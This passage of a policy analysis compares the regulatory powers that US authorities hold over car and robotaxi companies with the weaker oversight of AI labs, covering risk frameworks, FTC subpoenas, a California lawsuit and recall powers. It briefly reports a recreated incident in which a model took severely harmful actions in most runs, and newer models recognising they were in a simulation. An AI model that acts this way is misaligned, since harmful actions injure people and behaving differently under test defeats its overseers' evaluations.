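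These laws concentrate on very large harms. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI wrote the framework to comply with the California and European rules, and it defines a systemic risk as a foreseeable event that could kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. One patient's death after bad medical advice would fall far below that level, whereas a robotaxi company must report a crash to NHTSA if even one person is taken to hospital. OpenAI says in the framework that it assesses these risks for models it has released and, only in some cases, for those it uses internally.

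Governments are also using older laws. In October the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly wanted documents about incidents, safeguards and privacy, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. A subpoena can force a company to hand over records it would rather not share with METR. But the commission is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, much as California did when it challenged Tesla's product names, and a company can be honest about a product that is still unsafe.

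On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026). The allegation has not been proven, but it has some support because OpenAI restarted testing two days after its security investigation began. OpenAI also told Axios that it had previously lacked sufficient security controls to catch such incidents, and that its models had advanced faster than it expected.

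### Powers over cars that have no AI counterpart

| Power over car companies | Closest US equivalent for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|
| California can require a permit before testing or deployment | None |
| California can suspend a driverless service immediately | None, short of a court order |
| NHTSA can pursue a recall and check whether the remedy worked | None |
| The NTSB can investigate without the company's consent | Reviews by invitation, or a lawsuit |
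| NHTSA receives reports of individual injury crashes | State reports of critical incidents |

The lack of a recall power matters even when a lab is candid. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident and found that the model took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The result is uncertain because the newer models correctly said they were in a simulation. If NHTSA had comparable evidence that a repair had only partly worked, it could open a recall query and demand more data. Anthropic mostly decides for itself whether the improvement in its models is enough.

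Some lawmakers have proposed an "AI Kill Switch" bill, but President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, gives the European Commission some power to restrict or withdraw a model.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment and support independent assessments. This is more cooperative than Uber's attitude in 2016, when it refused to apply for a California permit. OpenAI has also proposed that all labs demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of ability, partly because a lab that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the proposal does not specify the first threshold or what a lab would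 have to do to pass it.
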